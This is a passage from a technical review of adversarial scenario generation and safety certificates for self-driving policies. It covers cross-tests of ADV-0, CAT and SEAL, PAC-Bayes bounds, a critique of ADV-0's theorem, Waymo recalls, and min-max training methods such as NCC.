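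Some of the held-out gain may also come from slower driving. The planner's mean acceleration fell by 98% and 131% in those scenes. A fall of more than 100% presumably means the average changed sign, so on balance the car slowed down where it used to speed up. Guo and colleagues interpret the lower acceleration as caution in unfamiliar surroundings. The same generator produced the attacks in both sets of scenes, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to other generators.

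### Rare situations from real logs

Recorded traffic provides a test that none of these generators produced. For ADV-0, the researchers searched another 500 Waymo scenes for four kinds of rare situation:

- a time to collision below 0.4 seconds;
- two road users crossing the same spot less than a second apart;
- harsh braking or very abrupt changes in acceleration;
- unusual patterns of movement.

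They ran the policies in these scenes with log replay and again with reactive traffic, in which the other cars follow simple driving rules and respond to the ego vehicle.

| Training | Near misses, reactive traffic | Near misses, log replay | Time when only hard braking could avoid a crash, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 63% | 61% | 34% |
| Heuristic attacks | 74% | 69% | 49% |
| CAT | 83% | 75% | 45% |
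| Log replay | 90% | 85% | 70% |

ADV-0 has a clearly lower near-miss rate, but that rate is a poor measure of safety. A run counts as a near miss if the time to collision falls below one second or the gap falls below half a metre without a collision, so a policy could lower its rate by crashing instead. The policies trained on log replay had near misses in 90% of runs, so they can have crashed in at most 10%. The ADV-0 policies could in principle have crashed in up to 37%, and the results for these scenes don't include a crash rate.

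Other measures make that unlikely. The last column shows how much of the time the car would have had to brake at more than 6 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, and the figure is half as high with ADV-0 training as with log replay. In reactive traffic, the shortest time to collision averaged 0.99 seconds for ADV-0 and 0.59 for log replay, and frequent crashes would have lowered ADV-0's average. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the averages give equal weight to four small categories, which make up 7.4%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 5.2% of the scenes, or about 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes.

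The ranking in the table also differs from the ranking in generated traffic. CAT did slightly better than heuristic attacks in the cross-test, but here the policies trained on heuristic attacks had considerably fewer near misses than those trained with CAT.

### When gains in generated traffic don't reach real scenes

A third cross-test, in *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025), does report crashes in difficult real scenes. SEAL's attacking car reacts to the ego vehicle instead of following a fixed path to the end, and is designed to make the ego vehicle brake or swerve as well as to hit it. The paper compares training on SEAL's attacks with training on CAT, on GOOSE (a generator that learns by trial and error how to bend the attacking car's path) and on no attacks.

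The hardest test consists of 100 unmodified Waymo scenes in which the interacting road users ranked in the top fifth on an existing risk score. The table gives median crash rates over four seeds.

| Training | GOOSE traffic | CAT traffic | SEAL traffic | Ordinary logs | Hard logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 37% | 46% | 50% | 21% | 38% |
| GOOSE | 35% | 47% | 46% | 23% | 42% |
| CAT | 27% | 32% | 34% | 15% | 38% |
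| SEAL | 27% | 32% | 36% | 15% | 29% |

CAT training carried over well to other generators. It lowered the crash rate by 14 points in CAT traffic, and by 10 and 16 points in traffic from two generators not used in training. It made no difference in the hard real scenes. Robustness across several generators therefore does not guarantee robustness to difficult human traffic, even when the scenes come from the same dataset.

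The generated tests also did not separate the two best methods. Policies trained on CAT and SEAL had almost the same crash rates in all three kinds of generated traffic, but in the hard logs SEAL's crash rate was nine points lower. A developer who had only the generated tests would have had no reason to prefer SEAL based on crash rates.

CAT training also increased road departures. In CAT traffic, the CAT-trained policy left the road in 40% of runs, compared with 22% for the policy trained without attacks. Both reached their destination in 32% of runs. CAT training had in effect replaced collisions with road departures, which a test that counts only crashes would record as a success. The SEAL-trained policy left the road in 24% of runs and reached its destination in 42%.

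The hard logs also have a weakness, because the other cars don't react. In one example from Stoler and colleagues, the CAT-trained policy hesitates while merging, and the car behind runs into it. A human driver behind might have braked, so log replay probably exaggerates the penalty for hesitation. Still, the policies are far from human performance. Stoler and colleagues found that the best trained policy crashed in 29% of the hard scenes, while replaying the recorded driver's own path led to a crash in 1%.

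### A test that could settle the question

The strongest test would be a shared set of real crashes that no generator had been trained on. The set would need to come from outside the Waymo recordings and include what the current attackers leave out, such as pedestrians, cyclists and several vehicles misbehaving at once. Each scenario would have to start early enough for a good driver to avoid the crash. Peng and colleagues' nuCrash collection comes fairly close, but its crashes are generated.

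The set would also need to be much larger than the present tests. If two policies crash in 30% and 25% of scenes, and their outcomes differ in 15% of scenes, a test needs about 470 scenes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Training more copies of each policy doesn't remove this requirement, because the copies are all tested on the same scenes.

The failures also shouldn't all come from attacks on a single policy, because one planner's crashes would be an unfair test of another. When Guo and colleagues attacked three planners, the lane-following planner was hit mostly from the side, while the Intelligent Driver Model was hit about equally often from the front, side and rear. The third planner, partly learned from data, failed half as often as the other two but crashed at about 20 metres per second, compared with about 2 for the others.

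None of these cross-tests includes a policy trained for just as long on more varied ordinary traffic, which researchers would also need to find out whether the adversary matters. In the self-play experiments with different numbers of maps, adding maps cut collisions by far more than any adversary has here. If variety alone matched adversarial training on real crashes, general driving skill would better explain the gains in ADV-0's cross-test.

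A test based on real crashes would still depend partly on a generator, because a traffic model has to supply the other driver's response once the policy under test departs from the record. The groups taking part could at least agree on a model that none of them had used in training, and repeat the test with a second model to see whether the ranking changes.

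## Whether a guarantee over generated scenarios holds on the road

Testing two policies on the same set of real crashes would show which one handles dangerous traffic better. A certificate goes further and bounds how often a policy fails. If a generator supplied the scenarios, the bound holds for the generator's traffic, and applying it to the road requires a further argument about how generated and real traffic differ.

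### A million runs without a failure

The simplest certificate needs no theory of driving at all. A tester fixes the policy, draws $N$ scenarios independently from the generator and runs the policy in each. If the policy fails with probability $p$ under the generator's distribution, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^N$. This chance is below 5% whenever $p$ is above

$$1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N},$$

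where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. A tester who sees no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most $3/N$. A million clean runs give a bound of 3 in a million. With one failure among them, the bound is 4.7 in a million.

The same rule applies to road miles if crashes on different miles are independent. If a car drives a million miles without a crash, we can say with 95% confidence that its crash rate is at most 3 per million miles, which is about the human rate in Michigan's records. Showing in this way that a car has no more fatal crashes per mile than American drivers would take nearly 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

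The rule holds only if the tester chooses the policy before drawing the scenarios. If an engineer tests 100 policies and reports one that never failed, the bound weakens to $\log(100/0.05)/N$, or 7.6 in a million. An engineer who repairs each failure and then reruns the same million scenarios has no certificate, because passing may only mean that the software now handles those scenarios.

More simulation doesn't make up for a wrong generator. If the total variation distance between real and generated traffic is $\epsilon$, the failure probability on the road after $N$ clean runs is at most $3/N+\epsilon$. For the traffic model that understated hard cut-ins by a factor of five, $\epsilon$ was 0.0004, so the bound is 403 failures per million after a million clean runs and still about 400 after a billion.

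### Choosing and certifying a policy with the same scenarios

Engineers usually want to train on their scenarios as well as test on them, which the $3/N$ rule doesn't allow. PAC-Bayes theory allows it at a price (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct"). Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, extended a 2018 conference paper that applied the theory to robots. Their robot uses a mixture of policies, which means that it picks one policy at random before each run. The method has three steps:

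1. Choose a starting mixture $M_0$ before seeing any scenarios.
2. Draw $N$ scenarios independently and record what each policy costs in each of them, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Choose the mixture $M$ that minimises the bound below.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of scenarios, the average cost of $M$ in new scenarios from the same distribution is at most

$$\hat C(M)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(M,M_0)+\log(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}},$$

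where $\hat C(M)$ is its average cost in the $N$ recorded scenarios. The KL divergence here compares two mixtures of policies, not two kinds of traffic, and it is the price of fitting the data. If $M_0$ weights 50 policies equally and $M$ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is $\log 50$, or 3.9 nats. If $M$ equals $M_0$, it is zero, since the data had no influence on the choice.

In the main example, a simulated wheeled robot drives for five seconds at 2.5 metres per second through 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. It steers using 20 distance readings, and its 50 policies differ in how sharply they turn away from nearby obstacles. Majumdar and colleagues used a tighter form of the bound to certify the rate of collision-free runs with 99% confidence, and estimated the true rate from 100,000 further environments.

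| Environments used | Certified success | Estimated true success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The PAC-Bayes certificate from 100 environments is about as good as one could hope for, because it matches what a test in fresh environments would give, even though the same 100 environments were also used to choose the policy. If a tester ran a single finished policy in 100 fresh environments and saw nine crashes, the exact binomial calculation would certify 82.1% at the same confidence.

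Using 1,000 simulated environments, the same method certified an 88.6% success rate for a small drone, which then completed 18 of 20 real flights among obstacles. This result agrees with the certificate but is weak evidence for it, because a drone with a success rate of only 75% would complete at least 18 of 20 flights about one time in eleven. The drone also flew with a simulated depth sensor, so the flights tested its physical motion but not its real-world sensing.

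Driving needs far smaller failure rates than these. If every run succeeds and the mixture stays at $M_0$, the tighter form of the bound is about $\log(2\sqrt N/\delta)/N$. For a million scenarios and 95% confidence, the bound is 10.6 in a million, three and a half times the figure from the $3/N$ rule.

### Certificates that allow for a shift

Majumdar and colleagues also certified policies for every distribution within a stated KL divergence of the training distribution. They trained the robot among mostly small obstacles and tested it among obstacles averaging 11 centimetres larger in radius. They could calculate the divergence between the two distributions, 0.0819 nats, because they had designed both. With 5,000 environments, they certified a success rate of at least 80.3% for any distribution within that divergence of the training distribution. The estimated success rate among the larger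 obstacles was 91.8%.

Most of that gap comes from the radius rather than a shortage of data. The robot's failure rate was about 5.5% in the training distribution, but it can reach about 17% in a distribution 0.0819 nats away. Even with unlimited data, the certified success rate could therefore be no higher than about 83%.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that a KL radius adds the same penalty whichever controller the engineer chooses. This is true of the simple form of the bound, but in the form behind the 80.3% the penalty depends on the failure rate. They replace the KL radius with a Wasserstein radius $r$ and a penalty of $r\,L(K)$, where $L(K)$ is the most that controller $K$'s loss can change per unit change in the disturbance. A controller that reacts smoothly to disturbances therefore gets a better certificate. Their method also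 allows losses with no upper limit. But they can compute $L(K)$ efficiently only for linear systems whose equations don't change over time, and a crash indicator has no finite $L$, because it jumps from 0 to 1.

Counting near misses as failures avoids the jump. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this in a safety filter, a program that lets a fast policy drive but can hand over to a cautious backup. At every time step, the filter simulates many runs for each of several possible handover times. It counts the runs in which the safety margin falls below $L\beta$, where $\beta$ is the furthest that any real disturbance may lie from its simulated counterpart and $L$ is the margin's sensitivity to disturbances. It then picks the latest handover for which the bound on the failure probability is acceptable. If all 300 simulated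 runs for a handover keep a margin of at least $L\beta$, the failure probability is at most 1% with 95% confidence, even after the shift from simulation to reality.

Cherenson and colleagues tested the filter on models of a simple steered vehicle, a Formula 1 car and an F-16 fighter. The guarantee covers each time step separately and requires a backup policy already shown to be safe. It also requires $\beta$, a limit on every disturbance, so a single real event unlike anything in the simulation breaks the assumption, however rare it is. Cherenson and colleagues suggest tuning $\beta$ when it is unknown, but a tuned value gives no guarantee.

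Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, certify where a system will go rather than how well it will perform. From sampled trajectories, they compute a region for each time step, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, that will contain a new trajectory with a stated probability. They also bound how far that probability can fall if the distribution shifts. If trajectories move by $r$ on average, at most a share $r/R$ of them can move further than $R$, so the probability for a region with a safety margin of $R$ falls by at most $r/R$. The demonstrations are simulations with convex regions.

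All four methods take the size of the shift as an input and do not measure it. In driving, they would let us derive a claim about crashes from a claim about the gap between generated and real traffic, but the claim about the gap would still need evidence.

### ADV-0's bound on real-world return

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* offers a bound for driving itself. It uses a discounted return, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. Write $J(Q)$ for the policy's average return when the attacking car's path comes from distribution $Q$. With $G$ for the trained generator and $P$ for the traffic prior, Theorem B.6 states that

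$$J(\text{real}) \ge J(G)-\frac{\gamma\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(G,P)},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and the divergence is an average over scenes. Theorem B.8 gives a matching upper limit on safety costs such as collisions. The proof has four steps:

1. It writes the difference in return between two kinds of traffic as a sum over time steps.
2. It bounds each step's contribution by $2V_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between the generators behind them.
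3. It puts the traffic prior in place of real traffic, on the assumption that a network trained on large numbers of recordings is a "high-fidelity approximation" of reality.
4. It converts total variation into KL divergence by Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

The third step assumes that robustness in simulation carries over to the road. After that step, the formula contains only the adversary and the prior, which are both programs, so no measurement of real traffic could change the penalty. The paper also describes real traffic more loosely, as any distribution in a region around the prior. A proof for that case would need a second penalty for the distance between the prior and real traffic.

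The penalty is also very large, by a calculation that is not in the paper. ADV-0's experiments use a discount of 0.99, for which $\gamma\sqrt2/(1-\gamma)$ is 140. If the divergence is only 0.01 nats, its square root is 0.1 and the penalty is 14 times $V_{\max}$. Returns can't differ by more than $2V_{\max}$ in any case, so the theorem's guarantee is weaker than this trivial one. The bound is informative only if the divergence is below about 0.0002 nats. The safety version has the same problem, since at a divergence of 0.01 nats its penalty is 14 times the largest possible total cost.

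Most of the excess comes from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here. The proof adds up a possible error at every time step, as if the generator redrew the traffic each time. But ADV-0 draws the attacking car's path once per episode, and the average return in an episode is then just a function of that path, with values between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$. Applying Pinsker's inequality directly to the whole episode gives

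$$|J(P)-J(G)|\le \sqrt2\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(G,P)},$$

which is 0.14 times $V_{\max}$ at 0.01 nats, a hundredth of the original penalty.

Even this repair helps little against an attacker as selective as ADV-0's. The policy trains on paths that the program has picked from 32 candidates, and this selection also changes the training distribution. Always picking the worst of 32 independent draws from the prior produces a divergence of up to $\log 32-31/32$, or 2.5 nats. At that upper limit, the direct penalty would be 2.2 times $V_{\max}$, again more than the whole range of returns.

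### A lower bound without the penalty

If the prior really were reality, no penalty would be necessary. The ideal attacker $G^*$ in ADV-0's theory is the distribution that minimises

$$J(G)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(G,P).$$

Every other distribution $Q$ scores at least as high on this sum, so

$$J(Q)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\;\ge\;J(G^*)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(G^*,P).$$

Now let $Q$ be the prior $P$. The divergence of $P$ from itself is zero, so $J(P)\ge J(G^*)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(G^*,P)$. The return in ordinary traffic therefore exceeds the return against an exact adversary by at least $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(G^*,P)$. An exact adversary would justify adding this small term to the lower bound, whereas Theorem B.6 subtracts a large one.

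Rearranging the same inequality gives a statement about any real distribution $Q$:

$$J(Q)\;\ge\;J(G^*)+\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(G^*,P)-\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\big].$$

The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from an identity in the paper's proof of the ideal attacker's formula. By that identity, the two sides of the bound differ by exactly $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,G^*)$, so the bound is tight when real traffic resembles the attacker's. If real traffic is no further from the prior than the attacker's traffic is, the policy's return on the road is at least its return against the attacker. If real traffic is further away, the guaranteed return falls by $\tau$ for each additional nat of divergence from the prior.

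For example, the brisk policy A from the two-scenario world loses 0.5 in a cut-in and nothing otherwise. At a temperature of 0.4, the exact adversary raises cut-ins from 2% to 6.6% of traffic, which makes A's average loss 0.033. The bound becomes an upper limit here because the example uses losses.

| Cut-ins in real traffic | Divergence from the prior (nats) | Bound on A's average loss | A's true average loss |
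|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 6.6% | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 10% | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.050 |

For comparison, adding a square-root penalty to the adversary's result, even in its direct form, gives a limit of 0.16 for the first row.

A higher temperature raises the guaranteed return in traffic close to the prior, but the guarantee then declines faster as traffic diverges from the prior. ADV-0 selects attacks at a temperature of 0.1, so an extra nat of divergence would lower the guaranteed return by only 0.1 points, while its returns are mostly between 25 and 55. But an exact attacker at that temperature would almost always choose the most damaging paths that the prior allows, so $J(G^*)$ would be close to the worst case and the guarantee would be very weak.

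Two quantities in the formula are hard to obtain. The first requires an exact adversary, because a trained one that misses worse attacks makes the policy look better than it is. The second is $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$, the divergence of real traffic from the prior, a term that Theorem B.6 avoided by assumption.

### What lies outside the bound

If the prior gives zero probability to something that happens on the road, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. For example, a network that predicts the path of one car can't produce a pedestrian or a ladder falling off a van. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* acknowledges that its assumption here is strong, and restricts its guarantee to events that are rare but still plausible under the trained generator.

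The divergence depends heavily on whether the prior gives a kind of encounter a tiny probability or none at all. Suppose one real encounter in a million is of a kind that the prior gives a probability of one in a trillion. This adds only about 0.00001 nats to the divergence, whereas a probability of zero would make the divergence infinite. No practical test of the generator could distinguish these two probabilities.

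A guarantee may also fail on new maps and starting states. In ADV-0, the generator chooses a path within a recorded scene, and the theorems average over the distribution that the scenes came from, so they don't cover a change in that distribution, such as a move to a city with different junctions. Even without such a change, a finite set of scenes leaves sampling error. With 100 test scenes, Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the true crash rate is at most 12 percentage points above the measured one, at 95% confidence.

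Sensor faults can make a policy crash in traffic it would otherwise handle. The proof describes the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the policy's action and the other car's path. The adversary can't choose dirt on a camera or a missed detection, because these aren't part of the path and generally aren't part of the simulated state. The function also represents the physics of the car and the road. If real brakes take longer to act than simulated ones, the policy can fail on the road in a scenario it passed in simulation, even if the traffic distribution is exactly right.

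All of these gaps can be added to a certificate, provided that someone can measure them. Suppose a certificate limits the crash probability to $b$ for real traffic of the kinds that the generator can produce. Let $\alpha$ be the share of real encounters that it can't produce, and let $\eta$ be the probability that the real car crashes in an encounter where the simulated car didn't. Then

$$\Pr(\text{crash on the road})\;\le\;b+\alpha+\eta.$$

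A bound $b$ of 3 in a million is worth little if $\alpha$ or $\eta$ might be one in a thousand.

### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Waymo, which runs a large fleet of driverless taxis in the United States, recalled its vehicles several times in 2026 over problems of this general kind. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter of 17 June from the US road-safety regulator, acknowledges a recall of 3,871 vehicles. According to the regulator's report, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

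Waymo's recall over construction zones was its second in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). A column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), reports that the May recall covered about 3,800 robotaxis because some couldn't avoid flooded stretches of road. At the end of November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

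The recalls don't show what Waymo's simulator contained or how the company tested its software. A policy may fail in some construction zones even if the simulator includes such zones, or real zones may combine signs, cones and traffic in ways that the simulated ones don't. DoNews distinguishes the two reported causes: failing to recognise a closure, which is a fault of perception, and recognising some hazards but ranking them wrongly, which is a fault of planning.

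The recalls do show how much can go wrong without a hostile driver. An adversary that can only redirect one nearby car cannot create cones, closure signs or standing water. A policy could therefore have a strong, correctly proved guarantee against cut-ins and still drive into a closed lane.

The dates of the incidents also suggest that they may not be independent. The Washington Times lists one incident in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five there on 19 April, and seven cars that drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Thirteen independent incidents would give an estimate of the failure rate with a relative error of about 28%. If incidents on the same day share a cause, there are only three independent observations, and the error is about 58%. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one unusual closure can cause many of them to fail. The $3/N$ rule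 and the PAC-Bayes bound both assume independent draws, and a million miles driven past the same few roadworks provide far fewer than a million independent draws.

### Measurements that could carry a certificate to the road

Recorded traffic alone can't put an upper limit on $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$. Even if the generator could have produced every one of $N$ recorded encounters, up to $3/N$ of real traffic may be of a kind it can't produce, and any such share, however small, makes the divergence infinite. Any upper limit therefore depends on an assumption about unrecorded traffic.

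Comparing only some features of real and generated scenarios, such as the gaps and speeds in cut-ins, gives a lower bound on the divergence between the full distributions. A large value therefore proves that the generator is wrong, but a small one doesn't prove that it is right.

Another common check is how much probability the generator gives to new recordings. The average negative log probability equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of real traffic, and that entropy is unknown. Dividing the possible paths into a finite number of cells ensures that the entropy isn't negative, so the average is a valid upper limit on the divergence, but a loose one. With 1,000 equally likely cells, even a perfect generator would average 6.9 nats, and a KL radius of that size allows nearly any crash rate.

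Measuring only what the policy's safety depends on is more practical. Suppose that in simulation the policy fails only in hard cut-ins, which make up 1 in 10,000 generated scenarios, and that it fails in 1% of those. An engineer then searches 100,000 recorded encounters and finds ten hard cut-ins, the number expected from the generated frequency. With 95% confidence, the true frequency of hard cut-ins is at most 1.7 in 10,000. If the policy also fails only in hard cut-ins on the road, and in 1% of them, its failure rate there is at most 1.7 in a million. For the same policy, a KL radius of 0.001 nats gave a bound of 226 in a million.

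The 1% figure also needs checking, because hard cut-ins on the road may be more difficult to handle than generated ones. Ten recorded cut-ins without a failure would show only that the policy fails in at most 26% of them. Confirming the 1% would take about 300 without a failure, and the engineer would have to search some three million encounters to find that many. The argument also assumes that the policy has no other way to fail, which searching the generator's scenarios can never fully establish.

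The terms $\alpha$ and $\eta$ require different data. For $\alpha$, a fleet could record how often its cars meet something the generator cannot represent, such as an unfamiliar kind of road closure. If none appears in $N$ independent encounters, $\alpha$ is at most $3/N$ with 95% confidence. For $\eta$, engineers could run the same scenarios on a test track and in the simulator and count how often only the real car crashes. If that never happens in 300 pairs, the same rule gives a limit of 1%. This is far too loose for ordinary driving but useful if the pairs are all hard cut-ins. Those make up 1 in 10,000 encounters, so a 1% disagreement there adds only one crash per million encounters. Ordinary driving would still need separate evidence, most obviously from road miles.

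One can also obtain a guarantee without using the divergence between real and generated traffic. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the generator to produce candidate policies but not to certify them. The method draws many synthetic data sets from the generator, trains one policy on each, and uses the resulting collection as the starting mixture $M_0$. It then reweights the policies according to their cost in independently drawn real environments, and PAC-Bayes theory gives a bound for the distribution those environments came from. For a robot arm that grasps mugs, the generator could simply make hollow cylinders. A bad generator leads to poor policies and a weak bound, but the bound remains valid.

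For drone navigation and grasping, Agarwal and colleagues certified success in 80% to 95% of new environments. Doing the same for driving would be difficult because every candidate policy would have to be run in the real environments. A company can't send hundreds of half-trained policies onto public roads, so it would rebuild recorded scenes in a simulator. That would bring back both $\eta$ and the question of how other drivers would have responded. The scenes would also have to be independent draws from the traffic the car will meet, and recordings from one fleet in a few cities don't meet that condition.

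Bounds as low as human crash rates would still take millions of scenes. Each certificate applies only to a particular policy, so engineers would have to reuse the scenes to certify the next version of the software. Reuse is valid only if they haven't used the same scenes to fix the software's faults.

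## Whether the min-max problem can be solved at scale

Robust training and robust certificates both depend on finding the adversary's best attack. This is easy in the two-scenario world because the adversary has only one probability to choose. In a driving simulator, the policy is a neural network, the adversary usually is too, and an exact test of one attack requires a full simulated drive.

### Why taking turns can fail

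The obvious method is to alternate between updating the policy to lower the loss and updating the adversary to raise it. The quickest way to update a neural network is to follow a gradient, but most driving simulators don't supply one. Even when a simulator does, the gradient can become useless over long drives. If a small change in the attacking car's path grows by 10% at every step, it is about 2,000 times larger after 80 steps. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead of the simulator's gradient, but it takes many runs and gives noisy estimates.

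Training the policy and the attacker against each other can also fail to converge. Let $x$ be how far the policy keeps to the right of its lane and $y$ how strongly the attacker favours cutting in from the right, and let the loss be $xy$. The solution is $x=y=0$, where neither side can gain by changing its own value. But if both sides repeatedly take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, the policy moves away from the attacks, the attacker switches sides, and the pair spirals outwards, doubling its distance from the solution about every 139 steps.

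A third problem is that the adversary collapses onto one attack. Once it finds one that works, it gets no reward for finding another, so the policy trains on few kinds of attack. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that a standard reinforcement-learning adversary, trained from scratch to output whole paths, failed to converge in preliminary experiments.

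Reliable methods exist for min-max problems in which the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the policy's parameters and concave (dome-shaped) in the adversary's. When both are neural networks, neither condition holds. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to PAIRED, which estimates regret with a second policy, in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. PAIRED's guarantee applies at an equilibrium, but training is not guaranteed to reach one.

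### An adversary that only sets probabilities

Monette and colleagues' own method, NCC (for "nonconvex-concave"), makes the adversary's side simple. The adversary no longer generates anything. It gets a fixed list of $N$ scenarios and chooses a probability $y_i$ for each. If $s_i(\pi)$ is the policy's score in scenario $i$, meaning its loss or regret, the problem is

$$\min_\pi\max_y\;\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,s_i(\pi)+\alpha H(y),\qquad H(y)=-\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\log y_i.$$

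The first term is linear in the probabilities, however complicated the driving is. On its own, it would lead the adversary to put all the probability on the highest-scoring scenario. The second term, the entropy, is largest when the probabilities are equal, so it rewards the adversary for spreading them out. It also makes the objective strongly concave in $y$, so the adversary always has exactly one best choice of $y$.

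Training then goes as follows:

1. Give every scenario the probability $1/N$.
2. Draw a batch of scenarios using the current probabilities.
3. Run the current policy in all $N$ scenarios and record the scores.
4. Take a small gradient step to improve the policy on the batch.
5. Take a larger step that raises the probabilities of high-scoring scenarios, then correct the probabilities so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
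6. Repeat from step 2, and keep the best policy found along the way.

The lane example shows why a spreading term and a fast adversary help. Subtract a penalty $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}y^2$ from the loss $xy$. The attacker's best answer is now $y=x/\alpha$, and an attacker that adjusts quickly stays close to it. The policy then faces a loss of about $x^2/(2\alpha)$, an ordinary bowl, and moves steadily to the bottom. (In this small example the penalty is enough by itself if it is large compared with the step size. The proof for neural networks also needs the adversary to be the faster player.)

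### What the theorem promises

Monette and colleagues prove that NCC reaches an approximate first-order equilibrium, where no small change to the policy's parameters or the adversary's probabilities gives that side more than a tiny improvement. This guarantee is weaker than finding the most robust policy. The very slow policy C could be such a point if driving slightly faster, without also learning to react to cut-ins, makes its worst case worse. Policy B might be better, but no series of small improvements leads from C to B.

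The theorem also guarantees only that at least one policy produced during training qualifies, which may not be the last. It assumes that the list is fixed, that the score is the exact quantity the policy is trained to reduce, and that the policy gives every action at least some minimum probability.

Its learning rates are far from practical. The theorem sets the policy's learning rate in proportion to $\alpha^2/B^3$ and the adversary's to $1/B$, where $B$ measures how sharply the objective can bend. The proof keeps every probability above a minimum, which can't exceed $1/N$, so $B$ is at least $\alpha N$. With 4,000 scenarios, the policy's learning rate would have to be at least 16 million times smaller than the adversary's, ignoring constant factors. Monette and colleagues used a ratio of 100 in two of their three test environments.

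The experiments depart from the theorem in other ways too, because the version that follows it performed worse. The practical version uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and can replace low-scoring scenarios with new ones. NCC had its largest lead over earlier methods in XLand-Minigrid, a family of grid-world tasks. Scenarios there were scored by learnability, which isn't the score the theorem assumes, and the listed value of $\alpha$ is zero, which removes the strong concavity it needs. The theorem therefore can't explain that result. The regret version, whose score does fit the theorem, did best in the hardest solvable mazes of another grid world, but none of the tests involved driving.

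### The reference is uniform

The entropy term also determines which traffic the policy becomes robust to. If $u$ is the distribution that gives every scenario the probability $1/N$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(y,u)=\sum_i y_i\log\frac{y_i}{1/N}=\log N-H(y).$$

Since $\log N$ is a constant, adding $\alpha H(y)$ is the same as subtracting $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(y,u)$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution. NCC's adversary is therefore the KL adversary with a fixed temperature $\alpha$, except that it reweights the uniform distribution instead of traffic frequencies. Its optimal weights are again exponential, $y_i\propto e^{s_i/\alpha}$.

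In the two-scenario world, this changes which policy ranks first. At a temperature of 0.4, an adversary that starts from equal probabilities raises cut-ins to 78% of policy A's traffic, compared with 6.6% for one that starts from real frequencies.

| Reference distribution | Penalised loss of A | Penalised loss of B | Penalised loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic frequency (2% cut-ins) | **0.019** | 0.022 | 0.090 |
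| Uniform (50% cut-ins) | 0.323 | **0.062** | 0.090 |

The uniform reference matches traffic if the list is a random sample of traffic. Of 100 recordings drawn at random, about two would contain aggressive cut-ins, so equal weights would give cut-ins the right share, about 2%. The match no longer holds once someone selects the scenes for difficulty or the program starts replacing easy scenarios with hard ones.

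A simple way to repair the mismatch is to subtract $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(y,q)$, where $q$ contains estimated traffic frequencies, instead of adding the entropy. The two differ only by a term that is linear in $y$, so the objective stays strongly concave and the convergence proof still works, as long as no frequency is zero.

### Rescoring 100,000 scenarios

Step 3 runs the policy in every scenario on the list before each update. This is practical for a list of 4,000 in a fast simulator. NCC took 30% longer than uniform sampling in XLand-Minigrid and 61% longer in Craftax, a survival game.

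Suppose the list is a driving dataset with 100,000 eight-second scenes, simulated at ten steps a second. Scoring every scene once takes 8 million steps, while the CAT and ADV-0 policies trained for 1 million steps in total. At CAT's training speed of 250,000 steps an hour, one update of the probabilities would take 32 hours.

Faster simulators greatly reduce this time. The self-play simulator GIGAFLOW simulates 42 years of driving per hour. If every scene contained 50 vehicles, it would get through the 100,000 scenes in about two minutes. Ten thousand updates would still take about twelve days, so the amount of simulation would have to be reduced somewhat even with GIGAFLOW.

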